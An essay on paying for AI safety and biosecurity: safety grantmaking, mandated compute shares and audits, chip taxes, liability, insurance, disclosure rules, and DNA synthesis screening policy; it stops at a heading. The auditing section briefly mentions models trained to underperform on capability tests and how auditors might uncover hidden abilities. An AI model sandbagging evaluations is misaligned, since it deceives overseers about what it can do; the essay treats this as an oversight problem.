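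In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading companies are to lose 80 percent of their value within two years. One respondent quoted Claude's estimate of 10 percent but would have guessed higher. Such a fall would reduce the founders' pledge to about $22 billion. Chen suspects that much of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth is also tied to AI, so their giving could shrink at the same time.

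Another respondent suggested that safety funding would matter less after a crash because AI development would slow. That depends on what caused the crash. If investors left because AI products made too little money, the danger might well lessen for some years. If they left after a serious accident, the need for safety research would grow just as its funding fell. Nonprofits could prepare by keeping reserves, and donors could sell shares early and put the proceeds into a fund for later grants.

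Donors with shares in AI companies also have a conflict of interest, because the research they fund may damage those companies. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, he and Cari Tuna moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, and the stake was worth about $500 million that November. Tuna said the move would direct any large return to philanthropy and remove the appearance of a conflict. The couple no longer stand to profit personally, but money for their causes could still depend on Anthropic's success.

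The rule Coefficient adopted in October 2026 for its new investments is stricter because the shares go to a charity that pays for mosquito nets. The charity will receive the shares immediately but does not expect cash from them for some time, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

The rule removes most of the financial incentive to favour those companies, since Coefficient cannot spend the proceeds on its own programmes. A weaker incentive remains because Coefficient has supported the malaria charity for 15 years, so a rise in the share price would help a cause it cares about and might reduce how much it needs to give. The policy is also only a default and covers future investments, so it does not determine what happens to older stakes.

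Public funding would not depend on the value of AI shares, although tax revenue might also fall in a crash. Its bigger weakness is staffing, because a government institute that cannot keep its researchers gains little from a larger budget. Governments could pay these researchers more, as some already do for other scarce specialists, or give long-term grants to universities and nonprofits that can pay more.

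## Taxes, spending requirements, liability and insurance for AI developers

Grants can pay for research that AI companies neglect, but they don't change the companies' incentives. Governments could change those incentives by requiring a minimum amount of safety work, taxing chips, making companies pay for harm their AI causes, or requiring them to insure against it. Investors could also press for more safety work if they knew how much companies do. A required minimum, which no major AI law appears to set, would raise spending most directly, but companies could meet it by relabeling other work as safety.

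### Minimum shares of compute

A safety spending minimum that applies to every company mainly corrects the market failure caused by competition, because a company doesn't fall behind by moving chips to safety work if its rivals must do the same.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposed one version of a spending requirement in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). Companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers. At least 25 percent would go to safety research whose code and results they publish, or to outside safety nonprofits. That would leave at most 5 percent for capability research. The group gives these numbers as examples and calls its proposals tentative.

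These requirements would be a large change for Anthropic. At its spending rate in the first half of 2026, 25 percent of compute would cost about $4.5 billion a year, more than six times what its safety computing might cost now. The share for paying customers and free users would have to rise from at most 34 percent to 70 percent.

The AI Futures Project would start with a safety minimum of about 5 percent, low enough that little would be lost if companies spent it all on capability. Anthropic's safety work may already take about 4 percent of its compute, so publishing the research would be a bigger change for the company than meeting the minimum.

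In Gan's separate model of three racing companies, a higher safety share led the companies to do more capability research as well, which left less for customers. The 70 percent customer minimum would prevent this.

A required minimum for safety work does not make a company care more about harm to other people, so it gives the company no reason to choose useful projects. If the minimum is measured in computing power, it also favours projects that need many chips over those that mainly need skilled people. Bengio, Hinton and others call for a third of research budgets to go to safety, which avoids this bias because budgets include salaries.

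A permanent minimum for safety spending would also be costly if the danger turned out to be small. Fist, Khan and colleagues propose in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the government wait until automated AI research passes a risk threshold, then give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safer work. But the government would have to set the threshold and prepare the incentives in advance.

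The AI Futures Project would eventually prefer to limit risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government might require companies to keep that chance below 1 percent a month. A company could then benefit from choosing a safer but less efficient design, a choice that wouldn't help it meet a compute minimum. But nobody can check such estimates, and the assessors would be under pressure from the companies they assess.

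### Who should give up the compute

Extra compute for safety research has to come from compute used to serve customers or from capability research. Gan compares the two sources in a model published in November 2026. The model covers one company over 18 months, from when AI can fully automate programming to when AI outperforms top experts at nearly everything. The company starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months.

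Safety research builds up knowledge, which reduces all later danger by the same proportion. At the starting share, it takes about eight months to halve the danger at any given level of capability. A larger share speeds this up:

Speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)

Here s is safety's share of compute. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because a company learns from studying the models it already runs. The other half depends on dedicated compute, with diminishing returns, so doubling s from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

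Customers have diminishing returns too:

Loss of customer services = 1 − √(i / 45%)

If i, the customers' share of compute, falls from 45 to 35.2 percent, customers lose about 22 percent of their compute but only 11.5 percent of the value of their services. That frees enough compute to raise safety's share to 14.77 percent for the whole period without taking any from capability research.

Every rule below the first row of the table costs customers the same 11.5 percent. The last row applies only if customers cannot use more than 45 percent of the compute.

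| Rule | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting shares | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers fund a constant safety share | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
| Customers fund safety in two stages | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52% |
| Customers fund safety in twelve stages | 50% | Over a third, falling to 5% | The rest | 51% |
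| Capability research funds a constant safety share | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 55% |

Safety spending works best early because knowledge gained then protects against more of the remaining danger. Customers also lose less from an early cut, since the company then has fewer chips and weaker models to serve them with. Under the twelve-stage rule, safety's share falls to 5 percent by the time AI is halfway to its final capability.

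Moving a unit of compute to safety reduces danger by 25 percent more if the compute comes from capability research than if it comes from customers, because slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up. But each percentage point taken from research also makes customers wait about three days longer for the finished system.

How much customers lose by waiting depends on how many of the research chips can serve them once the system is finished. If all of the chips could do so immediately, customers would get 95 percent of the compute, so they would lose a lot from a delay. If none could, customers would still have 45 percent and would lose much less. Taking safety compute from customers does less harm than taking it from capability research if customers would get more than 63.5 percent, the break-even point, but capability research should contribute as well if they would get less.

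The break-even point rises if customers give up more of their services, because each further cut hurts them more than the last. If they lost 34.5 percent, the break-even point would be above 100 percent, so capability research should contribute regardless of what happens to the chips afterwards.

The model's 75 percent chance of catastrophe is an assumption that Gan took from an example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed a level of productivity for safety research, set so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40 percent. The fall from 75 to 51 percent therefore shows only what these assumptions imply.

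The benefit almost disappears if safety research is much less productive. When Gan made it a quarter as productive and left the underlying dangers unchanged, the starting risk was 97.9 percent, and a constant safety share of 14.5 percent lowered it only to 96.8 percent. The break-even point depends much less on assumptions about starting risk and research productivity. It stays at 63.5 percent when the starting risk is 25 percent, and falls to 54.3 percent when safety research is a quarter as productive.

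Gan concludes from Anthropic's stock market filing that resources for safety should come from capability research, but the figures are too close to the model's threshold to settle the question. In the model, capability research is the cheaper source whenever it takes more than 64 percent of compute. At least 73 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, but that includes free users, safety research and internal use. Subtracting at most 7 percent for free users and about 4 percent for safety research leaves roughly 62 percent, which still includes internal use.

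Gan also cites the fact that Anthropic's customers want more compute than it can supply. This suggests that the company values using chips for research more than the revenue they would earn serving customers, partly because research keeps it ahead of rivals. A regulator who also counted the danger of that research would value those chips less.

Gan and the AI Futures Project disagree about when to slow down. In Gan's model, most cuts to capability research should come at the start, because an early delay gives safety knowledge more time to grow before every later step. The AI Futures Project wants most of the delay near the end, when AI systems are more dangerous but can also help more with safety research. It criticises constant compute shares because they add most of the extra time too early. The best timing depends a lot on how quickly AI makes safety researchers more productive, and Gan's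 main case assumes that it doesn't.

When customers pay for the extra safety research, the rule does not delay capabilities. With the 11.5 percent loss of services, even the rules that also cut capability research delay progress by less than six weeks. American companies might still object that foreign rivals would not have to follow the rule. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. It expects limits on American companies' compute to shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it.

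### Capability research under another name

A company can meet a required safety share without doing any more safety work. It might move reliability engineers into the safety department, or describe a training run as a study of how a model follows instructions. If the minimum counts only compute, the company could also run large, pointless experiments.

If the company in Gan's model reported a safety share of 14.77 percent but used all the extra compute for capability research, its customers would have paid to make AI development faster. The company would finish about a month early, according to Gan's equations, with no more safety research than before.

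Real safety research can also advance capability. Gan tested a case in which safety compute advances capability one-fifth as much as capability compute does. In that case, the constant safety share of 14.5 percent lowers the risk from 75 to 58.7 percent. Without this side effect, the risk would fall to 58.1 percent, so the side effect adds little risk when half of all compute already goes to capability research.

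Safety research's side effect on capability matters more under the AI Futures Project's proposal. The group assumes that the 25 percent of compute for safety would advance capability as much as another 5 percent for capability research would. Since only 5 percent would remain for capability research, the side effect would double the effective compute for capability.

The group thinks regulators would struggle to separate safety research from capability research, because companies know much more about the work and most projects mix the two. It would therefore require companies to publish the research they do with their safety compute. A company that used this compute for a capability project would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. An auditor would mostly have to check that the company had published the work, not decide whether it was safety research.

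Publishing also lets rivals use the safety research, which partly solves the spillover problem. A company would still get little of the benefit, but it could no longer respond by doing less than the minimum.

But a company that has to publish its safety research might protect its secrets by studying older models or simplified code, and the results might not apply to its best systems. Some results are also dangerous to publish, such as a test showing exactly which questions get a chatbot to give useful advice on making a virus. The AI Futures Project would exempt some code in advance and let researchers ask auditors for further exceptions. A company could use those exceptions to hide capability work, so auditors would need to see the full records.

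Publication does not guarantee quality either, because a company could publish thousands of safety experiments from which nobody learns anything. An agency could have outside scientists review a sample of the experiments, but that would require experienced researchers, who are already scarce.

### What an auditor would need to see

An auditor would first need the company's total compute, including rented chips and those owned by related companies. Otherwise, a company could report a higher safety share by moving its capability research to a subsidiary. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors can check now or soon.

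The auditor would also need records of how the company used the chips. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, many large companies already track computing by project, but they need common accounting standards. Anthropic says in its filing that it plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Its published estimate of safety's share relied on best-effort labels.

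Cloud providers can see whether chips are training a model or running one, but not whether the work is for safety or capabilities. Safety researchers also train models, and capability researchers run them to write code and create training data. An auditor would have to take a sample of projects, read the code, examine the results and ask the researchers what they were trying to learn.

Auditors checking the customer minimum would also have to look outside the company, because a developer could sell computing to a friendly firm, have it generate training data, and buy the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data. Auditors would need to see purchase contracts and the sources of training data.

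Regular tests of the models could catch false records. If a company reported cutting capability research to 5 percent of compute but its models kept improving at the old pace, it would need to explain the discrepancy. The company might train its models to do badly on those tests, but the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could detect this by training the models further on similar tasks and checking whether hidden abilities appear.

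All this requires about the same access as a trusted employee has. According to Zvi in *AI #197*, Anthropic has promised outside evaluators such access, and OpenAI now allows at least some form of it. Whistleblowers could also report problems that auditors miss.

Dean and Larsen expect strong audits to have a 6 percent margin of error. With that margin, a regulator might be able to enforce a 25 percent minimum, but not the 5 percent minimum that the AI Futures Project would start with. Publication is therefore especially important in the early years.

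### A tax on chips

A government could instead tax chips and pay for the research itself, an idea Jones raises. This mainly corrects the failure caused by knowledge spillovers, since public money can pay for research that benefits every company.

A 1 percent tax on AI chips would raise $4 billion in 2026 if $400 billion of the $730 billion in planned capital expenditure went to chips. This is more than twice what the main outside funders may give that year. The government would then face the same shortage of researchers and grantmakers as those funders, so it might have to start the tax well below 1 percent or build up a reserve from the revenue.

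A chip tax does much less to address harm to other people. It costs a company the same whether the chip answers recipe questions, trains a dangerous model or runs a safety experiment. To make companies account for the danger they create, the tax would have to rise with the risk of the work, which brings back the problem of classifying that work. Gan also cites research by Guerreiro and colleagues, who found that taxes are not enough when developers disagree about the risk.

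A tax would have an uncertain effect on racing. It would leave every company with fewer chips, which, in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, would reduce the danger in a race between many companies but increase it in a race between a few.

A high tax in one country could also push companies to build data centres abroad. A tax on the few companies that design the chips would be harder to avoid, but some of the cost would fall on buyers who have nothing to do with frontier AI. Both effects would probably be small if the tax were 1 percent.

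### Liability for harm

Liability directly addresses the externality, because a company that has to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. It doesn't require a regulator to define safety research, and a company gains nothing in court by labeling a useless project as safety work. It also lets the company choose the cheapest precaution that works.

The main limits of liability are that companies cannot pay for the largest disasters and that victims may be unable to prove who caused them. A no-fault rule would partly solve the second problem, because victims would have to show that the company's system caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. Lawmakers could also make one company exclusively liable, so that victims would not have to sue every firm that built, sold or modified the system.

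Courts could make companies pay for some of the largest risks in advance. Suppose an accident does $10 million of damage, but one in 1,000 such accidents would cause a $5 trillion catastrophe. A court could add $5 billion to the damages for that risk, while the company is still able to pay. But judges would have to estimate the odds of a catastrophe that had never happened, and companies might become less willing to report small accidents.

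The model by Choi and colleagues implies that full liability could delay useful products. Full liability also would not solve the spillover problem, and companies that expect lawsuits may hesitate to publish research that shows what they knew about a danger.

### Insurers that pay for research

An insurer that covers every large AI developer would gain from research that makes any of them safer. Trout argues that such an insurer could therefore fund shared safety research, as insurers have done in other industries. It could also audit its customers, charge careful companies less and refuse to cover dangerous practices.

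Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a new method lowers each of five companies' chance of causing a $500 billion disaster by one in 5,000. Each company has $100 billion of its own to lose and insurance that would pay victims another $20 billion.

| Who pays for the method | Expected loss avoided by the payer |
|---|---|
| An insurer that covers one of the companies | $4 million |
| An insurer that covers all five | $20 million |
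| A mutual insurer, owned by all five companies | $120 million |
| A government that counts all the harm | $500 million |

If the method cost $40 million, only the mutual and the government would pay for it. The mutual's figure is higher because its owners would save their own assets as well as the insurance money. Sharing one insurer solves the spillover problem, but nobody in the private market accounts for damage beyond what the companies and their insurance can pay.

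Insurance can also make companies less careful, because the insurer pays part of the cost of an accident. This effect, called moral hazard, grows with the amount of cover. A company as rich as Google could pay a $20 billion claim itself, so insurance would weaken its existing incentive to avoid accidents. Trout thinks insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent accidents outweigh moral hazard.

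Insurers have often failed at this. Trout describes cases in which they underpriced policies to win customers, failed to coordinate, encouraged superficial compliance, or helped customers hide information to avoid liability. If several insurers competed for the same AI companies, a strict one could lose business to a lenient one, and none would want to pay for research that lowered its competitors' costs.

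Trout would prefer a narrow requirement for a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, which ordinary policies usually exclude. This would encourage them to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual. He doesn't expect such an insurer to appear unless the government requires the cover. A company could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned, since the money would stay within the same business. Trout thinks a no-fault rule, exclusive liability or both would fit best with this arrangement.

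A single mutual insurer could set common standards without losing customers to competitors. But its owners would be the AI developers it is supposed to discipline, and they might agree on rules that suit them all. They would share an interest in avoiding an accident that damaged the industry, but not in preventing every harm to the public, so a regulator would probably have to oversee the insurer.

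The price of insurance alone would not change safety spending much. If a company had a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $20 billion claim, the expected cost would be $20 million a year. Halving that risk would lower its premium by roughly $10 million a year, which is small compared with the $700 million that Anthropic's safety computing might cost. Insurers would have more influence by refusing cover if a company could not legally operate without it.

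The insurer would also have to estimate the chance of accidents from almost no past cases. If its estimate were too low, it might fail after the first disaster. Trout has a commercial interest in AI insurance, but his argument for a single insurer shared by competing companies is persuasive, because such an insurer is one of the few ways to make private companies pay for research that helps their rivals.

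### Pressure from investors

Investors cannot reward safety spending they don't know about, and even Anthropic's new shareholders cannot tell how much the company spends on safety. A disclosure rule would give them this information by requiring every large developer to report safety's share of its compute and staff costs.

The AI Futures Project suggested in August that companies could begin by sharing how they allocate their compute. It thought they were unlikely to do so on their own because sharing this would not help them compete. In November it called verified disclosure of compute allocation "a promising first step toward pacing the frontier".

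Disclosure might not raise spending on safety. Anthropic warned investors that the returns on its safety work were unclear, and some investors might respond by asking for less of it. Most shareholders also have little financial reason to want precautions against the largest disasters, because their own losses are limited.

Large funds with shares in many industries could lose more from an AI disaster than their stakes in AI companies. Suppose a pension fund owns $1 billion of shares in an AI company and $99 billion in other companies. If a disaster wiped out the AI company and a tenth of the value of the rest, the fund would lose $10.9 billion. It would therefore have good reason to support precautions that cost the AI company some profit.

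Putting the figures in official accounts would also make relabelling riskier. Shareholders can sue over seriously misleading statements, so a company's lawyers would check a safety figure in the accounts more carefully than one in a blog post. They might respond by defining safety so vaguely that the figure meant little, so a disclosure rule would need common definitions.

### What existing rules require

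Existing rules mostly require developers to do things that cost money, without setting how much they must spend. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, is a voluntary example. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have internal teams and independent auditors check their controls, and put a board committee in charge of oversight. Gan points out that the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research.

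California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published safety plans and incident reports. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* groups Illinois's SB 315 with these two laws because they share requirements, and calls on Congress to build a national law on them. OpenAI published the blueprint on 2 June 2026, a day after a White House executive order on advanced AI, according to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

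The EU AI Act imposes broader duties, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Neither the Act nor the California and New York laws set a minimum safety budget, and the Illinois law doesn't appear to either.

Complying with these laws could still be expensive. A company that needed 50 people at $1 million each to write plans, run tests and answer regulators would spend $50 million a year, equal to 0.4 percent of Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025. The laws would add less than that to safety spending, because the largest companies already did much of this work.

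Penalties affect how seriously companies take such duties. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with $50 million in yearly costs, though bad publicity might matter more than the fine. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

One clear advantage of conduct rules over a required safety share is that a company that finds a cheaper way to test its models can keep the savings instead of having to spend them on something else. In that case, a lower safety share would be a sign of progress. But a conduct rule works only if the conduct it requires is good enough, and a company that writes its own safety plan can promise little and keep that promise at low cost.

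Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group, wants federal standards to address that weakness. Its proposal (ARI, 2026) would set minimum contents for developers' published safety plans, require independent checks, and let the government see models that companies use only internally. Demanding standards could raise safety spending much more than a duty to publish a plan, without requiring developers to spend a set percentage on safety.

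Some proposals use spending only to decide which companies a law should cover. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), for example, suggests regulating companies whose compute or yearly spending on AI research exceeds a certain amount. Companies would then have to measure their research budgets, and a regulator could later use the same accounts to check what share goes to safety.

A federal spending requirement looks unlikely in the near future. According to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, an AI bill could get the 60 votes it would normally need in the Senate after the 2026 elections. But President Trump opposes binding AI regulation, and overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. 80,000 Hours sees better prospects for narrower measures that both parties support, possibly including whistleblower protection and mandatory incident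 reports. These measures would make it easier to catch companies that mislabel their research, but would not require companies to do more safety work.

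## Getting biotechnology funders and suppliers to pay for biosecurity

In October 2018 Douglas Friedman proposed that investors set aside for biosecurity 1 percent of the money they put into young biotechnology companies. His paper, *Instituting Biosecurity Investment*, was for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. It is unclear whether any investor adopted the idea. Governments have made more progress with companies that sell synthetic DNA. Checking orders costs these suppliers fairly little, and requiring all of them to do it would remove the advantage of skipping the checks. But the US rules of late 2026 cover only buyers with federal funding.

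### One percent of early investment

Friedman compared biosecurity with cybersecurity. Nearly every new company needs a cybersecurity plan to satisfy its investors, and many investors provide a ready-made one, which reduces the cost of planning. He asked why investors didn't treat biosecurity the same way.

He pointed mostly to a lack of experience. Most investors don't know much about biosecurity, so they seldom ask founders how someone could misuse their product. The founders are often university scientists, whose training covers biosafety much more than biosecurity. Courses that include biosecurity tend to focus on work with pathogens, so a founder who engineers yeast may think it doesn't apply.

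Investors' incentives probably matter at least as much as their knowledge of biosecurity. A cybersecurity plan protects their money, but a biosecurity plan mostly protects other people, and teaching investors about biosecurity would not change that.

Friedman gave examples of what 1 percent could pay for as a company grows.

| Investment in the company | 1 percent | What it might pay for |
|---|---|---|
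| $250,000 | $2,500 | An outline plan and a few hours with a consultant |
| $2.5M | $25,000 | A more specific plan, or some staff time |
| $20M to $50M | $200,000 to $500,000 | A dedicated employee, or 5 percent of research staff's time |
| $100M or more | $1M or more | Depends on the company |

In 2017 investors put roughly $480 million into 38 early-stage synthetic biology deals. Setting aside one percent of that for biosecurity would have provided $4.8 million, or about $126,000 per deal. If each company had needed only $25,000, the total cost would have been $950,000, about a fifth of the money set aside.

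The amounts in the table don't show what biosecurity costs, because Friedman calculated them from the percentage. He admitted that the right percentage was hard to determine, and expected some companies to need less than 1 percent as they grew. A more serious weakness is that a company's funding doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous its work is. A three-person company studying a dangerous virus might have $2,500 for biosecurity, while a maker of laundry enzymes with $50 million would have to spend $500,000.

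Friedman called for a pilot programme with at least one leading investor or company. NTI then planned a working group for 2019 to encourage investors to fund biosecurity. Its fact sheet for the group names no investor that had adopted the 1 percent, and it is unclear whether any did later.

### The Bio Funders Compact

In June 2024 NTI and CEPI, an international coalition that pays for vaccine development, launched a pledge for organisations that fund life science research. Signatories of the *Bio Funders Compact* (2024) promise to review proposals for biosafety and biosecurity risks before funding them, and to check afterwards whether researchers follow good practice. They also promise to write a plan for carrying out the pledge, put a person or team in charge, and share what they learn with other funders.

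None of these promises specifies an amount of money. The compact suggests that funders consider spending a fraction of their grants on better safety and security practices, but this is one of several optional examples, and it gives no percentage. Another is a contract clause that lets a funder suspend or end a grant after a serious violation. Such a clause might influence a laboratory more than a small set-aside would, because the laboratory could lose the whole grant.

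In August 2026, NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact* page listed only the three signatories that had joined at the launch: CEPI, the Global Health Security Fund and Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic biosecurity fund. CEPI and Sentinel Bio already worked on preventing pandemics, so the pledge probably changed their behaviour less than it would change an ordinary venture investor's.

Funders also meet at the Bio Funders Forum, which NTI and CEPI first held in October 2024. At the second meeting, in May 2025, they discussed how to weigh a project's risks against its benefits to society. According to NTI's *Biological Research Funders Prioritize Stronger Biosecurity and Biosafety Practices*, participants compared their own reviews and saw a preview of a tool for assessing proposals. NTI published guidance for such assessments the same year.

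NTI does not report any change in what the signatories spend or which projects they fund. Some changes may have gone unreported, since a funder that turns down a risky project has little reason to announce it. The compact suggests that funders share records of the research they decline. Even a yearly count of declined projects would help show whether the reviews make a difference.

### What screening costs a supplier

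A supplier that screens its orders pays for software to look for dangerous sequences, and for staff to review suspicious orders and verify customers. It may also lose impatient customers. As the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) points out, voluntary screening favours companies that avoid the cost.

Suppliers also see little danger to themselves. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon, and misused DNA would be hard to trace to its maker without good records. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay by Sentinel Bio staff for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, gives both as reasons more suppliers don't screen.

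Several tools for checking sequences are free, so software is no longer the main expense. Verifying a customer takes more work, since someone may have to look up publications, employers and sanctions lists. IFP cites a study in which this cost $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI, which was at least as accurate. A gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210, so for a customer who orders only once, AI would cut the cost of verification from 7 to 20 percent of the price to between 0.6 and 1.7 percent. Letting researchers prove their identity once and then order from any supplier would save more.

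*Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026), by the policy research institute RAND Europe, assumes that suppliers will flag 0.5 to 4 percent of orders under new rules and that each flagged order will cost €100 to review and resolve. That is an average of €0.50 to €4 per order across all orders. RAND Europe thinks the real cost could be lower.

These estimates come largely from people who want more screening. Sentinel Bio, whose staff wrote the IFP essay, also helped pay for RAND Europe's study. Suppliers' own accounts would be better evidence.

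Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) found another cost when they interviewed DNA suppliers and their customers for *Competitive Compliance*. Nearly all the interviewees said the biggest cost was uncertainty about what counted as good enough screening. Suppliers didn't know whether they were spending more than their competitors, and scientists didn't know which orders a supplier would question or what documents it would accept. Hovde and her colleagues support mandatory screening, but their finding is plausible. It suggests that clear rules could save money even for suppliers that already screen.

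Cheaper tools reduce what a supplier spends on screening, while universal rules keep it from losing orders to competitors that don't screen. Suppose a supplier fills 100,000 orders a year at a profit of $10 each. Screening costs $2 per order, or $0.50 with cheaper tools, and the supplier loses 5 percent of its orders if competitors don't screen.

| Situation | Orders | Profit per order | Yearly profit |
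|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 100,000 | $10.00 | $1,000,000 |
| Only this supplier screens, at $2 per order | 95,000 | $8.00 | $760,000 |
| Only this supplier screens, at $0.50 per order | 95,000 | $9.50 | $902,500 |
| All suppliers screen, at $2 per order | 100,000 | $8.00 | $800,000 |
| All suppliers screen, at $0.50 per order | 100,000 | $9.50 | $950,000 |

Cheaper screening tools save this supplier more than a universal rule does, but a supplier that screens alone still earns $97,500 less than if it didn't screen. Even if screening were free, lost orders would cost it $50,000. Under a universal rule, it could also raise its prices to cover the cost of screening, because no competitor could undercut it by skipping the checks.

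The total cost would be small for the industry. Hovde and colleagues estimated the US market for DNA synthesis at $1.6 billion in 2024. If screening cost 1 percent of sales, the total would be $16 million a year, more than three times what Friedman's proposal would have raised from early-stage deals in 2017.

### Screening rules in late 2026

A 2024 US framework required researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders, but it accepted suppliers' own statements that they did. On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced it with a stricter policy that takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that federally funded buyers will have to use certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA),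 verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will write the standards and test whether the screening works. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which are machines that make DNA inside a laboratory.

Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, so universities have a strong reason to supervise purchases. The government can also use its law against fraud.

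But the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a supplier that serves only those customers has no duty to screen. A future administration could also revise the policy, and NIST's work depends on funding.

Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close the gap. The Senate bill, introduced in January 2026, would have the Secretary of Commerce require all gene synthesis suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Both bills were still pending in mid-November. NTI wants Congress to pass a combined version early in the session that begins in January 2027.

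Frequent changes to the rules also create problems for suppliers. They had been preparing for an earlier federal standard that was due to become stricter on 13 October. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reported eleven days before the deadline that the promised guidance had not appeared. The White House announced the new policy about three weeks after the deadline.

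The European Union's Biotech Act would require screening in every member state, but it was still a proposal when RAND Europe published its study in March 2026. At that time, some European suppliers were screening voluntarily, while others did less or nothing. IFP wrote in June that governments had not yet put any mandate into practice.

The British government named mandatory screening as a priority in 2025, according to IFP. The government's progress report of July 2026, the *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), lists no screening law among the year's main achievements, so screening in Britain was probably still voluntary. The government did invite the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, to present its study of the costs and benefits, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026).

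### Promises, grant conditions and legal duties

RAND Europe compared three ways for the EU to increase screening over ten years. Its estimates of lost orders cover research that moves abroad or that scientists give up because of the rules.

| Route | Net benefit per year | Orders lost |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | €193M | None |
| Conditions on EU research grants and purchasing | €1.1B | 0.1 percent |
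| Legal duty on all suppliers | €4.6B | 0.6 percent |

A legal duty has the largest net benefit despite its higher cost. RAND Europe estimates that it brings €6 of benefits for every €1 spent, which implies a cost of about €0.9 billion a year. Most of that cost comes from compliance by companies and researchers and from lost or delayed research. Each lost order costs the EU about €1,000, although the estimate ranges from €100 to €3,100.

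The benefits of screening depend heavily on the chance of a pandemic. RAND Europe assumes a 1 percent chance in 2027 of a biological event as harmful as Covid-19, and assumes that this chance rises as the DNA market grows. In about 7 percent of its simulations, screening costs more than it is worth. Roughly a quarter of the risk in its model comes from accidents at laboratories with permission to handle dangerous pathogens, and the study assumes that screening would do nothing about these accidents.

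RAND Europe adapted its model from the British study, which found £3.50 of benefits for every £1 spent and a net benefit of £150 million a year. That net benefit is about £2 per person in Britain, compared with about €10 per person in the EU. Because two versions of the same model differ so much, the ranking of the three routes is more reliable than the amounts.

The ranking makes sense because, if only a few suppliers screen, someone they turn away can easily buy elsewhere. In IFP's model, raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10 to 20 percent hardly reduces the risk, but the benefit grows quickly once the share passes 50 to 60 percent. Voluntary screening can therefore cost suppliers money without reducing the risk much.

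IFP's goal is for more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen orders by 2030. Hovde and colleagues cite an estimate that 20 percent of orders go unscreened, but this doesn't show that the industry is close to IFP's goal, which counts suppliers rather than orders. If a few large suppliers screen and many small ones don't, most orders can be screened even though most suppliers don't screen.

Voluntary promises have also helped by showing that large suppliers can screen orders and stay in business, which makes a legal duty to screen easier to defend. Investors could also ask about dangers unrelated to DNA orders, such as misuse of an engineered organism. Requiring a plan suited to the company's work would probably achieve more than requiring it to spend a fixed 1 percent on biosecurity.

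Governments can attach conditions to grants without waiting for a new law, and those conditions can cover much more than DNA purchases. In July 2026 the US government banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which includes experiments likely to make a biological agent more harmful. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, institutions with federal life science funding must now check all such research against the new criteria, appoint a responsible official and train researchers every year. Complying costs institutions money that probably won't appear in counts of biosecurity grants.

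The main weakness of grant conditions is that they don't apply to private money, which pays for much of synthetic biology. Buyers also need to know which suppliers qualify, but IFP warns that a public list of suppliers that screen orders would help criminals avoid them.

A legal duty on suppliers would also cover private buyers, but it needs independent tests of screening. The 2024 US framework let suppliers certify their own compliance, and later tests showed that some did not screen well enough. The United States can pursue both the new grant policy and a legal duty, since NIST can develop such tests under the policy while Congress considers the bills.

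### Costs for small suppliers

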